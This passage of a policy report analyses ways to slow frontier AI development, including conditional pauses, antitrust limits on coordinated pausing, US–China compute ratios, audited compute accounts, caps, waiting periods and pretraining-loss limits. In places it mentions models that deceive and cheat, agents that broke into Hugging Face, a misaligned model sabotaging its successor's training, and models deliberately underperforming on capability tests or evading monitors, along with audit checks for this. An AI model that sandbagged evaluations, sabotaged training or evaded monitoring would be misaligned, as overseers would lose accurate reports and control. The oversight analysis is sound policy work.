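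The weakness of a trial is that it is hard to tell whether it has worked. In one of the race models in the previous section, a trailing company works at full speed until it has caught up, even if it intends to slow down afterwards. If it is four months behind, it will look throughout a two-month trial like a company that never intends to slow down, and the leader may resume just before its rival would have joined. A longer trial is more informative but requires the leader to give up more.

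Irving doesn't think conditional pauses are necessarily easier to get than unconditional ones, and he finds Alexander's account of the game theory too simple. To make a conditional pause, a company has to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies seldom do. OpenAI avoided this difficulty in the summer of 2026 by tying its two-week pause to its own monitoring and security standards. That kind of pause is easier to end sensibly, but it doesn't offer rivals a pause in exchange for theirs.

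### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei rejects a halt for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and companies can build it safely. Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Amodei thinks slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these dangers. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent that time on alignment.

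The case for staying in the race rests partly on what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a safety practice, some job candidates choose the company because of it. Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes create similar pressure.

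Amodei concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Since Amodei also says that the strategy still works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading, Mowshowitz doubts that being ahead is worth the acceleration it causes.

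The net effect of Anthropic holding back depends on how rivals respond to its work. If they mostly copy its safety practices, Anthropic would lose useful influence by falling behind. If they mostly copy its methods or speed up in response to its releases, Anthropic could reduce total capability by staying a little behind the leader, even if it kept all its chips. Amodei's evidence comes from the experience of one company's recruiters and covers only the copying of safety practices.

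Amodei's proposed speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer may not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version as an experiment. A developer can still use its chips for other work during the waiting period, including research with older models, so the wait is no reason to give up any chips.

Lifland finds the idea promising but too weak. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, a 60–90 day waiting period that starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement delays the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months. With a 14-day period throughout, the delays are about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These are all medians of wide distributions. If only Anthropic waits, the delay to the first such system anywhere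 could be smaller, because a competitor close behind it might build one first.

The deeper disagreement is about how much time the world needs. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the United States' lead over China. Lifland would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down.

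Lifland's plan is a conditional pause like Irving's, but by a country instead of a company. It has the same problem of judging intentions, but a government, unlike a company, can stop domestic rivals from taking up freed compute and can restrict chip exports. American companies therefore wouldn't have to choose to hold back while their competitors advance. The plan still depends on China responding to a signal that may be costly for American companies to send.

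In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) names three things that make advanced AI safer to develop, which are progress in safety research, the ability to judge how much risk a given step involves, and capability restraint. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, defines capability restraint as the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it, so a developer can have this ability without always using it. If a company that pauses alone learns how to stop its research and check that it has stopped, that practice may be worth more than the delay.

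Carlsmith thinks the hard questions are whether particular forms of restraint are feasible and desirable in practice, especially between countries. Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic regulation, but still fairly pessimistic. However, political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world, and governments have made efforts on the necessary scale before. A plan that looks infeasible in 2026 may become feasible later, which is relevant to both Amodei's first objection to a pause and Alexander's low odds for Plan A.

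### Should companies set the pace at all?

Some critics doubt that the companies are sincere, or that there is much to slow down for. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports the suspicion that Anthropic's warnings are a business strategy to attract regulation of frontier AI while the company keeps racing to develop it. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train" about self-improving AI. Anthropic's main evidence is that AI now writes more of its code, which another sceptic, Giansiracusa, took as a sign that the technology is helpful rather than alarming. Both spoke in June, before the sharp acceleration that Amodei dates to the summer and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Those events don't settle the doubt about motives, but a company that profits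 from a rule may still be right to ask for it.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that complex safety rules would entrench large companies, because Anthropic can hire people to comply with them and a ten-person start-up can't. It also argues that restrictions on openly available models would push customers towards renting models from companies like Anthropic. If this is right, Anthropic's calls for caution could leave a few developers, including Anthropic, with more of the world's compute and customers. The objection applies more to compliance rules than to a compute cap like the one in California's SB 27, which doesn't cover start-ups.

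Buterin also objects more broadly to a small group in one country deciding who benefits from AI, if AI turns out to be as important as industrialisation but not an immediate threat to humanity. Buterin therefore has some sympathy for Chinese and other developers that publish their models' weights. Alexander counts such developers among the careless rivals who would gain from a pause, so the two disagree partly about whether it would be a loss if these developers caught up.

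### When a whole country holds back

Arguments about China often confuse a pause by one country with a pause by both. Alexander parodied this in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, where a supporter proposes a mutual pause and an opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead during a unilateral pause. Forethought's Parrack addresses the harder, unilateral case and argues that the United States could slow its research even if China didn't.

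Parrack argues that the main American advantage is compute. The United States leads China by only a few months in research, and China could erase much of that lead by distilling American models or stealing their weights. But the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates is enough for 1.9 times the research speed. The American developer could give up some of that speed, use the time to improve safety and security, and still keep up.

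Dean and Larsen's illustrative developer cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19%. If a Chinese rival has 1/3.5 as much compute and uses 64% of it for capabilities research, the American developer can match that with about 18% of its own, so the cut would use up almost all of its advantage. To keep twice the rival's research compute, another option Parrack suggests, the developer would have to devote about 37% of its compute to capabilities research.

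The rest of the compute could run AI systems for businesses, defence and safety work. Parrack estimates that if China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for running AI. If the United States started with nine units of compute and China with one, they would have 8.5 and 0.5 units left. This assumes that American developers together use only as much compute for research as China does. If four American developers each used half a unit, the ratio would be 14.

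Parrack also thinks pacing might not slow a developer much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and it has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A steadier pace might have prevented some of these problems. But this evidence comes from one company, and it supports the argument only to the extent that slower research would have prevented the failures.

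Forethought considers three ways the compute advantage could fail. One is that China pools its compute and the United States can't. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one developer. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine, of which the leading American developer holds a fifth, or 1.8 units. If both sides spend 64% of their compute on research, pooling cuts the American developer's advantage in research speed from 1.9-fold to about 1.35-fold. If the American developer also cuts its research share to 19%, it advances only about 73% as fast as the pooled Chinese project.

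CSIS judged that China had enough chips to match a training run that used about 100,000, and might later match one that used 300,000 to 500,000, but that a frontier model might need millions by 2030. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed fairly small training runs, so the size of a single run is less of an obstacle than CSIS expected. Compute for experiments matters more, and China has less compute in total, which is a serious handicap for experiments even if it pools all of it.

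Export controls could also fail. A tenth of American compute is almost as much as China has in total. If American developers released that much and Chinese companies bought or rented all of it, China's compute would nearly double. Parrack's argument therefore holds only if American companies keep their chips or pass them on to users outside China. Compute that moves from one American company to another doesn't reduce the national advantage, so displacement of this kind is much less of a problem for this argument than for one about total capability.

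Finally, the United States might slow down too much and lose its lead by accident. At 1.9 times China's speed, it could make up a three-month deficit in a little over three months. But the 1.9 figure applies to developers with equally capable AI. If China had better models, they would speed up its research and the American recovery would take longer.

In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang cites similar figures but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months and its compute advantage at about sevenfold, and argues that Americans must overcome their fears of AI to pull further ahead. Wang sees the compute as a means to extend the lead, while Parrack would use part of the advantage for safety.

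Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but questions how much a lead in AI is worth. Having a slightly better model doesn't guarantee winning a war, which also takes factories, energy, minerals and allies. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of these, the United States might not be able to control it. If Bauschard is right, losing some months of its lead would do a country little harm, even if it had no large compute advantage.

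The compute advantage may make a deal harder to reach, though. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be ready to apply pressure for a mutual one. A plan to do twice as much research as China indefinitely would keep China in second place. It could work as a unilateral policy, since China wouldn't have to consent, but not as the terms of the international slowdown that Lifland wants.

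### Why companies can't simply agree to pause

Alexander's second choice, a pause among the most careful companies, faces a legal obstacle that a lone pause doesn't. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A company can decide by itself to stop training without making an agreement, but two companies that promise each other to stop are competitors agreeing not to develop or release products.

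Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits for competition against their harms. But they condemn a few kinds "per se", meaning without considering the justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. If a court classed a joint pause as one, the companies couldn't defend it by showing that it made AI safer.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe four versions of a pause in *Coordinated Pausing*. In each, a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities triggers a halt, and in some versions other developers must halt similar work too. Felstead explains how the antitrust risk changes with the form of the commitment:

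| Form of the pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Little |
| Developers agree to pause under set conditions | High, possibly illegal per se |
| Each developer contracts separately with the same auditor | Lower, but one company's failed test still limits another's output |
| The law requires tests and pauses | Largely disappears |

A voluntary pause is lawful but gives a developer no assurance that its rivals will pause too. To get that assurance, companies need commitments, notifications, checks and penalties, which a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement exists.

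A court that applied the rule of reason might still reject safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside the industry. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions and state attorneys general who aren't bound by a lenient federal policy.

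A conditional pause falls between a decision to pause alone and an agreement with competitors. A company that publicly says "we will stop if our competitors do" hasn't yet agreed on anything with them. But if they stop in response, a plaintiff could argue that the announcement was an offer and their pause was the acceptance. A developer could reduce this risk by tying its pause to its own safety tests, but the pause would then lack the incentive for competitors that makes Irving's version attractive.

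Antitrust law also complicates attempts to prevent displacement. A developer that pauses alone can keep its chips or choose whom to sublet them to. But it can't safely ask rivals to promise not to rent chips it gives up, because an agreement among buyers to limit purchases can also restrain trade. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, which could clarify when they would apply the rule of reason to a safety pause. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at defined capability thresholds, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring with each other.

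## Which rules would make one developer's restraint count?

A law that slows every developer can still let rivals offset the restraint of one that slows down further. If developers share a cap, rivals can use whatever part of it one developer leaves unused. Separate caps prevent this, though rivals may still get the chips that developer doesn't use. Not all the rules under discussion in 2026 fit these two types, and some that sound strict do little to stop others from offsetting the restraint of a developer that stays below its limit.

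### Audited accounts

Few of these rules would work unless outsiders could tell how a developer uses its chips. Dean and Larsen therefore begin by having the developer log every job on its chips, including who started it, the type of chip, the hours used and the data involved. If an AI agent started the job, the log links the job to that agent. The developer then sorts the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, partly by hand and partly with AI. Dean and Larsen count work that makes models both safer and more capable as capabilities research.

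The developer publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its conversion rates between chips and an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 projects that it did not class as capabilities research, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. An outside auditor then checks the accounts. Dean and Larsen want developers to publish the accounts where false statements carry a penalty, such as in financial reports.

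In the example accounts, capabilities research falls from 64% of compute to 19%. A little of the compute that serves customers also counts towards capabilities, because those exchanges are later used in training. Including it, the capabilities share is 66% before the slowdown and 20% after it.

Dean and Larsen think additional checks could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to mislead its auditors. If that means 6% of total compute, a developer that reports 15% might be using 21%. Unreported or misclassified compute weakens any cap, and a given error matters more when the cap is lower.

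Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every rule for slowing AI needs verified accounts of how developers allocate compute, including rules that never mention compute. For example, to enforce a ban on using new models for research, an auditor has to know that the developer isn't running them on other chips. Accounts would also help a developer that tries a conditional pause. Its rivals could check that it had cut its research, and it could see whether they were cutting theirs, though the accounts wouldn't show what any of them intended.

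California's SB 27 would require large developers to report how they allocate their compute. But Lifland and colleagues point out that independent checks would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the bill's compute cap. The bill also lets each developer choose how to count operations. This favours developers with many types of chip, because they have more ways to make their research share look small.

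### A cap on the share of compute

The second part of Dean and Larsen's proposal limits the share of its compute that a developer can put into capabilities research. Suppose the limit is 15% and a developer with 100 units of compute cuts its research share from 15% to 5%, while its rivals' limits stay the same. If it uses the ten spare units to serve customers, total research compute falls by ten. If it gives them up and rivals at their own limits take them all, the rivals can put only 1.5 of those units into research, so the total falls by 8.5.

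A share cap also gives developers a reason to keep their chips. Under a 15% cap, a developer that uses 64 of its 100 units for research can comply by moving 49 of them to other work, which leaves 15 for research. If it instead gives up research chips and keeps its other work at 36 units, it can run only 6.4 units of research, which is 15% of the 42.4 units it has left.

Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves itself very rapidly, by a year. They call the estimate rough, and it assumes a stricter limit than the 19% in their example accounts. Going from 64% to 15% cuts research compute 4.3-fold. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, this cut eventually delays each level of capability by the time compute takes to grow 4.3-fold, which is 12.6 months if compute quadruples every year.

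The agreement may be partly luck, because Whitfill and colleagues exclude the kind of self-improvement that Dean and Larsen want to delay. The slowdown formula for deep cuts, which covers AI researchers as well as experiments, gives a similar answer. It implies that a 4.3-fold cut slows progress about threefold, so six months of progress takes a year and a half. Six months roughly matches the timeline of the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters' median dates for an AI that outperforms human AI researchers range from May 2027 to later that year. However, the formula holds compute constant, so it would overstate the delay over longer periods, when new chips make up for the cut.

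The main weakness of a share cap is that it lets research compute grow as the developer adds chips. If the developer's compute quadruples in a year, its research allowance rises from 15 units to 60, nearly the 64 it used before the cap. Without the cap it would have used 256 by then, so the cap still limits its research. Each chip added to serve customers also raises the research allowance slightly, which makes expansion more attractive. A company with a large cloud business might get a generous research allowance without changing anything, unless the rule counted only the compute of its AI laboratory.

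It matters even more how many developers adopt the cap. Take three with 100 units each, all of which start with 64 units of research, and let research speed equal the square root of research compute:

| Who adopts a 15% cap | Total research compute | Fastest developer's research speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 192 | 8.0 |
| One, which keeps its chips | 143 (−26%) | 8.0 |
| One, which gives up chips to the other two | 171 (−11%) | 9.1 (+14%) |
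| Two, which keep their chips | 94 (−51%) | 8.0 |
| All three | 45 (−77%) | 3.9 (−52%) |

The total falls in every case, but the fastest developer slows down only if all three adopt the cap. If one adopts it alone and gives up chips, the other two speed up. Dean and Larsen hope that audited accounts would start a "race to the top", because a company could prove its restraint to rivals and the public. Without that race, partial adoption reduces duplicated work and the number of developers near the frontier more than it slows the frontier.

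A rule that requires more safety research wouldn't necessarily slow capabilities research either. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. If the developer takes the chips for additional safety research from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. When full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe in the model, moving chips from customers to safety research early on lowers that chance to 51%, which is within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. The result depends on assumptions about how much additional compute improves safety, which is very uncertain, but it is a good reason not to judge rules by total capability alone.

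### Limits on training runs and chip production

A cap on single training runs directly targets the largest models, but most research compute isn't used for final runs. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* puts the final run's share at about 10%. A developer with 64 units of research compute would then use about six for final runs and 58 for everything else. If a cap halved the compute for final runs, the developer could use the other three units for experiments, and its total research compute wouldn't fall.

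When one developer trains well below a cap on the size of training runs, its rivals still aren't allowed to exceed the cap. But they can use that developer's spare chips for as many permitted runs and experiments as they like.

The cap must also be low enough to affect the leading developers. Many of Anthropic's 2026 models used far fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, quoted in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves and reveals three powerful internal models"). A cap at that level would not have constrained those models.

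Under a cap on training runs, researchers would keep finding better methods that they couldn't yet use in a large run. Lifland calls this a software overhang and warns that another country might steal the unused methods. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* therefore treats run caps as a backstop to a cap and a tax on all research compute.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, goes much further in its draft international agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, track AI chips, and check how their owners use them. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. If one member stopped training entirely, the others still couldn't exceed the training limit or openly do the banned research, however many chips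 they gained.

The research ban is essential to this plan. At the central estimate of a sixfold efficiency gain each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need fewer than 10^24 in about two and a half years, and the training limit alone would no longer prevent it. But a research ban is far more intrusive than a compute cap, because inspectors have to judge what scientists are working on. Dean and Larsen's own proposal would gain governments a year, and they see the draft as one of the more durable arrangements that governments could use that year to put in place.

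A limit on chip production would slow everyone without requiring anyone to distinguish research from other work. For example, suppose the world's stock of chips has tripled in the past year, from 100 to 300 units, and governments freeze production at that year's rate of 200. Ignoring chips that wear out, the stock would reach 500 after one year and 700 after two. If it kept tripling, it would reach 900 and then 2,700.

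Under a limit on chip production, though, a single developer's restraint counts for less than in an open market, where lower demand may lead chipmakers to build less. If the limit keeps chips scarce, factories will make the full permitted number anyway, and another buyer will take whatever one developer doesn't want. The displacement rate is then 100%, as it is under a shared cap. A production limit lowers the total that developers compete for, but one developer's cut lowers the total further only if a second rule restricts what developers may do with the chips.

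It also affects everyone else who uses AI chips. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* raises this objection to bans on new data centres, which would limit customers' use of existing models as much as research on new ones. Such bans would also slow the work of specialised scientific programs like AlphaFold, most of which pose little danger.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period restricts which models a developer may use for its research, not how many chips. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes two versions. A lag lets developers do AI research only with models that are at least a set number of months old, or with newer ones that are no more capable. A freeze bars them from using any model above a fixed capability level.

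SB 27 would bar a developer from using a model for frontier research until some time after it last changed the model's weights. The bill leaves the length of this lag open. During the lag, the developer could still train the model further, test it, offer it to customers and use it for safety and security work.

The length of the wait matters a great deal. At the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying keeps a developer's research tools about 0.02 units behind its newest model. The 90 days at the top of Amodei's proposed range would keep them 0.14 units behind, and the nine months that AI Futures Project suggests would keep them 0.41 units behind. That last gap is about twice the one Ho and colleagues found between the best and tenth-best models.

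A lag has little effect while AI contributes little to research, but the effect becomes large once AI does most of it. AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, because people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself would expect the rule to burden them very little. A lag would also delay the point at which a misaligned model could sabotage the training of its successor. The public would also get new models before developers could use them for research, which would give everyone else more time to react.

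If one developer waits longer than it has to, the others' waiting periods don't get shorter, and it still has no reason to give up chips. But if the rule covers only a company's own models, a developer that is waiting to use its newest one could rent a rival's to continue its research. Lifland lists this among the things an auditor would have to check. elifland and romeo also consider a uniform lag, which applies to outside use as well. That would close this loophole, but it would also restrict university researchers and other customers who do AI research.

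SB 27 has another gap because its lag exempts models trained with 10^25 operations or fewer. Lifland and colleagues expect a newly trained small model to beat the older, larger ones that a lag of several months would allow. At the sixfold rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations to train today will be trainable within the exemption in about 15 months. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

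elifland and romeo consider compute caps about as good as lags or slightly better, and would prefer to have both. A cap slows research immediately, whereas a lag slows it most when AI systems do much of the work. The combination also limits what developers could do with spare chips during a wait, since running more experiments with older models would still count towards the cap.

### Limits on pretraining loss

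As methods improve, developers can train more capable models within any compute limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, therefore proposed in November 2026 to limit how low developers push the pretraining loss, a result of training that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Developers would commit to common limits based on this loss and other measures, and would cross each one only after reaching a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. One such milestone is finding a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

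This rule handles displacement within pretraining well. If one developer stops short of the limit, its rivals can use its chips to reach the limit sooner, but neither more chips nor better methods would let them go past it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who considers loss a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because efficiency seems to explain so much of the recent acceleration.

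Setting the limit is difficult when progress is uneven. Cotra and Denain found that the loss on OpenAI's test, which uses the company's own code, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards. A limit 0.05 below the current level would take more than two years to reach at the old rate, but less than four months at the new one. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

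Developers would also need a common way to measure loss. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and companies divide text differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 96, but one splits it into 120 tokens and the other into 160. Their average losses would be 0.80 and 0.60 per token, so a limit of 0.70 per token would stop only the second. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any such limit. A fairly easy solution is to test every model on the same text and divide the total loss by the number of characters.

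Kaplan's objections are harder to fix. One is that the loss misses gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the AI speed-limit idea") gives the scores that Kaplan reports for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's measure of overall capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
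| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

As the loss fell, a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

A loss limit would also encourage developers to move their chips into reinforcement learning. If one developer gave up chips, rivals already at the limit would use them for reinforcement learning too, so displacement would continue in a different stage of training. Kaplan thinks this stage carries more risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which its models learn by trial and reward, and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan adds that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model.

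Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) conclude in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a loss limit would help, but less than other rules. They find it plausible that reinforcement learning could already turn a current pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build even more capable systems despite the limit. They would like the proposal much more if it also restricted the search for better pretraining methods. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays a similar concern from Anthropic that developers might use the time they gain to find better ways to train.

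Kaplan would track three things besides loss: a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures cover reinforcement learning, but they are less precise than loss, and a capable model might deliberately do badly on the tests. Auditors could check for this by training the model further on the tested tasks, as AI Futures Project suggests. If its score then jumped, it had probably underperformed on purpose.

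### What to do with the unused part

If each developer has its own cap and can't sell unused allowances, its rivals can't use them. In a carbon market, such a ban would be wasteful, because trading makes cuts cheaper without changing total emissions. With AI, the buyer may pay more because it can get more capability out of the same compute, and the cap is meant to restrain capability. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* considers permit trading a poor fit because a computing operation in frontier research can do much more harm than one at a start-up. However, the ban also stops a careful developer with a valuable project from buying allowances from a careless one.

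Rivals below their caps can still expand when one developer cuts back. A regulator could prevent this by using audited accounts to set each developer's cap at its recent compute use. A rival that uses 80 units would then have a cap of 80 instead of 100, so it couldn't offset 20 units of another developer's cut. But developers that expect this rule will expand their research before the regulator measures their use. Basing the caps on an average over several past years would reduce that incentive, though it could be unfair to a fast-growing company.

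With a shared cap, a developer can get the same result by retiring its unused allowances, as some governments have done with carbon permits. If three developers share a cap of 300 units and one retires 50, the three can use at most 250 in total. The developer gives up the money it could have made by selling those allowances. At an assumed price of 50 cents per chip-hour, retiring the allowances for 100,000 chips would cost it $438 million a year. It would have to retire allowances every year, and the regulator would have to promise not to issue replacements.

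The regulator could also retire all unused allowances automatically, so that a developer would not give up a sale by holding back. If it also lowered the next year's cap by the same amount, the reduction would last. But a developer might then use its full allowance to avoid getting a smaller one the following year, as government departments sometimes spend the rest of their budget in December. Leaving the next year's cap unchanged would avoid this problem, but the developer would have to hold back again each year.

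A tax on research compute needs no allowances. When one developer cuts back, rivals still gain from cheaper chips, but the tax makes the saving a smaller share of what they pay. If a chip-hour rents for $2 and carries a $2 tax, a 10% fall in the rental price lowers its total cost by only 5%. The tax doesn't cap how much compute developers use, though, and *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* notes that it slows development less as companies become willing to pay more for compute.

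None of these arrangements stays equally strict for long without tightening. Suppose a developer's total compute quadruples every year and its algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold. A 15% share cap would then have to change as follows:

| Aim | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the share constant | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Keep research compute constant | 15% | 3.8% | 0.9% |
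| Let effective research compute double each year | 15% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Keep effective research compute constant | 15% | 0.6% | 0.03% |

The last two rows overstate how fast the cap must fall, because less research would also slow the gains in efficiency. Even so, keeping research compute constant takes the cap below 4% within a year. If auditors' estimates could be off by 6% of total compute, they couldn't tell whether a developer was complying with a cap that low. An absolute limit in chip-hours would need no adjustment for new chips, but the auditors' margin of error would still grow with the company's total compute.

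Tightening a rule also increases what a developer could gain by breaking it. Larsen and colleagues note that almost every slowdown builds up resources that could speed up progress later. A compute cap leaves chips that developers could move back to research, a lag leaves capable models they haven't yet used for research, and a loss limit leaves better methods. They still favour slowing down, because the benefit of extra time may outweigh the harm from faster progress later, and ending the limits gradually would avoid a sudden jump.

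The jump could be enormous if chips accumulated for years. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines AI Futures Project's plan for a deal between the United States and China that would pause software progress from about 2030 while both countries kept building chips. Total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, a breakdown of the deal in 2033 would compress a year of progress into about two weeks, and a breakdown in 2040 would compress it into about a day. Limiting chip production as well would keep the stockpile smaller, but it would also leave the countries with fewer chips for safety research and other uses of AI.
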